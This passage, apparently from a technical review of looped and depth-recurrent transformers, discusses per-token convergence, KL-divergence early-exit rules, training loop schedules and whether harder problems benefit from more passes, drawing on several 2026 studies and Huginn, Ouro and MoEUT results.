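Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how many passes each token takes to settle. The main model has the same 2-4-2 layout as Huginn but only 57 million parameters. It learned from educational web text (the FineWeb-Edu dataset), with an average of eight passes. After every pass $i$, the exit rule compares the model's output probabilities with those from the previous pass, and stops the token once

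$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_{i-1}) < \varepsilon$$

This avoids having to choose a block, because the coda always receives the state at the end of a pass, as it did in training.

The average divergence fell from 0.39 nats on pass 2 to 0.0005 on pass 8 and below 0.00001 on pass 16. Tokens differed in how soon they settled. On pass 6, 73% of them still had a divergence above 0.001, compared with 33% on pass 7 and 10% on pass 8. (Logan puts the median token's convergence at about pass 6, but by these figures it is pass 7.)

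| Token type | Mean exit pass |
| --- | --- |
| Space | 3.58 |
| Numeral | 3.81 |
| Punctuation | 4.16 |
| Word | 4.25 |

These exits must have used a looser threshold than 0.001, because 96% of tokens were still above 0.001 on pass 4. The number of passes always depends on the threshold. In the example with blocks A and B, B's output comes within 0.1 of its fixed point after five passes and within 0.01 after nine.

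The types also stopped in a different order in different models. In a smaller model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, spaces again stopped first, but numerals stopped last, after punctuation and words. Logan attributes the reversal to the text, because extra passes may help with the simple arithmetic in TinyStories, while numbers in the web text are often isolated and more passes can't improve the model's predictions. The two models also differed in size and in their average number of training passes (four and eight), so the text may not be the only cause. A larger evaluation gave the same order, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause, but Logan trained the larger model only once.

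If this explanation is right, a model can exit early either because a token is easy to predict or because more computation wouldn't improve the prediction. Exit depth alone would then not distinguish a space from an unpredictable number.

### Convergence and need

Logan's exit rule tests whether late-settling tokens need their extra passes by giving more passes to them and fewer to the others. At an average of three passes per token, the rule gave a loss of 3.231, compared with 3.272 when every token got exactly three. Eight passes for every token gave 3.189, so the rule closed about half of the gap between three passes and eight. At an average of five passes, its advantage shrank to 0.007 (3.192 compared with 3.199). Settling time therefore helps identify tokens that benefit from more computation, but most of that benefit comes in the first few passes.

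In other models, predictions can get worse as the state settles. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small models in which each block repeats before the next one starts. One version always made two passes in training. When Kolokolov ran it for six, the direction of the residual stream changed less and less, with the cosine distance between successive states falling from 0.020 to 0.003. But the state was converging towards one that the output layer had not been trained to decode, and the loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06 in one training run and to 3.43 in another.

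Logan's rule, which compares outputs instead of states, would have helped here. The predictions were still shifting by about 0.02 nats per pass, so a threshold of 0.001 would not have stopped the model. But the rule only compares the model's outputs with each other, so it can't detect when a stable output is wrong.

The training schedule also affects how much each pass does. Kolokolov's models multiply what each repeated pass writes by a learned number between 0 and 1. When training used one to six passes, these numbers were mostly 0.1 to 0.5, because the model had to be usable after a single pass and later passes became small corrections. When training used two to four passes, they were mostly 0.6 to 0.9, and the second pass changed the direction of the state about five times as much as in the first case. Four passes therefore don't do the same amount in both models, even with equal layer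 counts.

Logan also suggests that models can use additional passes only up to the average number used in training. The model trained with an average of four passes stopped improving at four, and the one trained with an average of eight stopped at eight. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they give reason not to assume that the point where improvement stops depends only on the text.

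Geiping and colleagues applied a similar exit rule to Huginn, with a threshold of 0.0005, on MMLU questions from different subjects. The model took 3.5 more passes on average on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, although mathematics would seem to require more calculation. This difference is easier to explain if the rule measures how long the output takes to stabilise, which could also depend on wording or on how many continuations are plausible. *Loop the Loopies!*, a 2026 paper on looped models, notes that a learned allocation of passes can correlate with token difficulty without necessarily generalising to longer inputs.

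### Harder inputs and more passes

Running the loop for fewer passes and checking the answers tests how many passes a problem needs more directly than waiting for convergence does. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) did this with puzzles of graded difficulty and a model that repeats a single block. Reducing the number of passes hurt accuracy much more on the harder puzzles, and additional passes helped up to about 64. The model was trained and tested with at most 64 passes, so the experiment can't show whether the hardest puzzles would benefit from more passes in a model trained to use them.

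*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that models that made more passes through the repeated layers during training could learn to combine more hops, although more passes did not always help. This is evidence that repeating layers can provide the serial steps a multi-hop problem requires without adding parameters.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are less clear. When writing out its working, Huginn solved no GSM8K problems after one pass and about 35% after 32, while HellaSwag needed only about eight passes to come close to its best score. These tasks differ in format as well as difficulty. On the ARC challenge set of multiple-choice science questions, Geiping and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the number of examples in the prompt. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes with no examples, after about 20 with one, and after 32 with 25 to 50. The number of useful passes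 can therefore triple without the questions getting harder. Geiping and colleagues think the model uses the extra passes to extract information from the examples.

A plateau can also mean that the model hasn't learned to use more passes. When Lu and colleagues made Huginn answer GSM8K problems without written working, accuracy rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written working, accuracy was 24.9% under the same strict scoring. The problems clearly required more computation than the model did for a single answer token, but repeating the core didn't help as much as writing out intermediate results.

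Wang and Reid decoded Ouro's states on three prompts of increasing difficulty. For a question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first pass. For a riddle about a country shaped like a boot, "Italy" appeared on the second pass. The answer to 47 + 38 settled in the middle layers only on the fourth pass. This order fits the idea that harder questions take more passes, but three prompts could easily differ in ways other than difficulty.

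### MoEUT on arithmetic

Csordás and colleagues, who found no deeper processing of harder problems in ordinary pretrained models, also tested MoEUT (mixture-of-experts universal transformer). This model reuses its layers and activates only some of their weights for each token. They suspected that sharing layers would help because anything learned for an early step would also be available for a later one. They trained MoEUT and a standard transformer, each with 244 million parameters, on the same mathematics problems.

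Erasing single tokens' states at different depths affected MoEUT's answers until later in the network than in the standard model, and the depth at which the effect stopped seemed to vary more with the input. MoEUT used more of its depth even when it also had to learn to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. But this comparison uses four examples, and MoEUT differs from the standard model in its experts as well as its shared layers.

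Using more depth also did not guarantee better results on longer problems. On multiplication and division chains longer than those in training, MoEUT got 63% right and the standard transformer 48% when both had learned only the answers. When they had learned the questions too, MoEUT got 36% and the standard transformer 41%.
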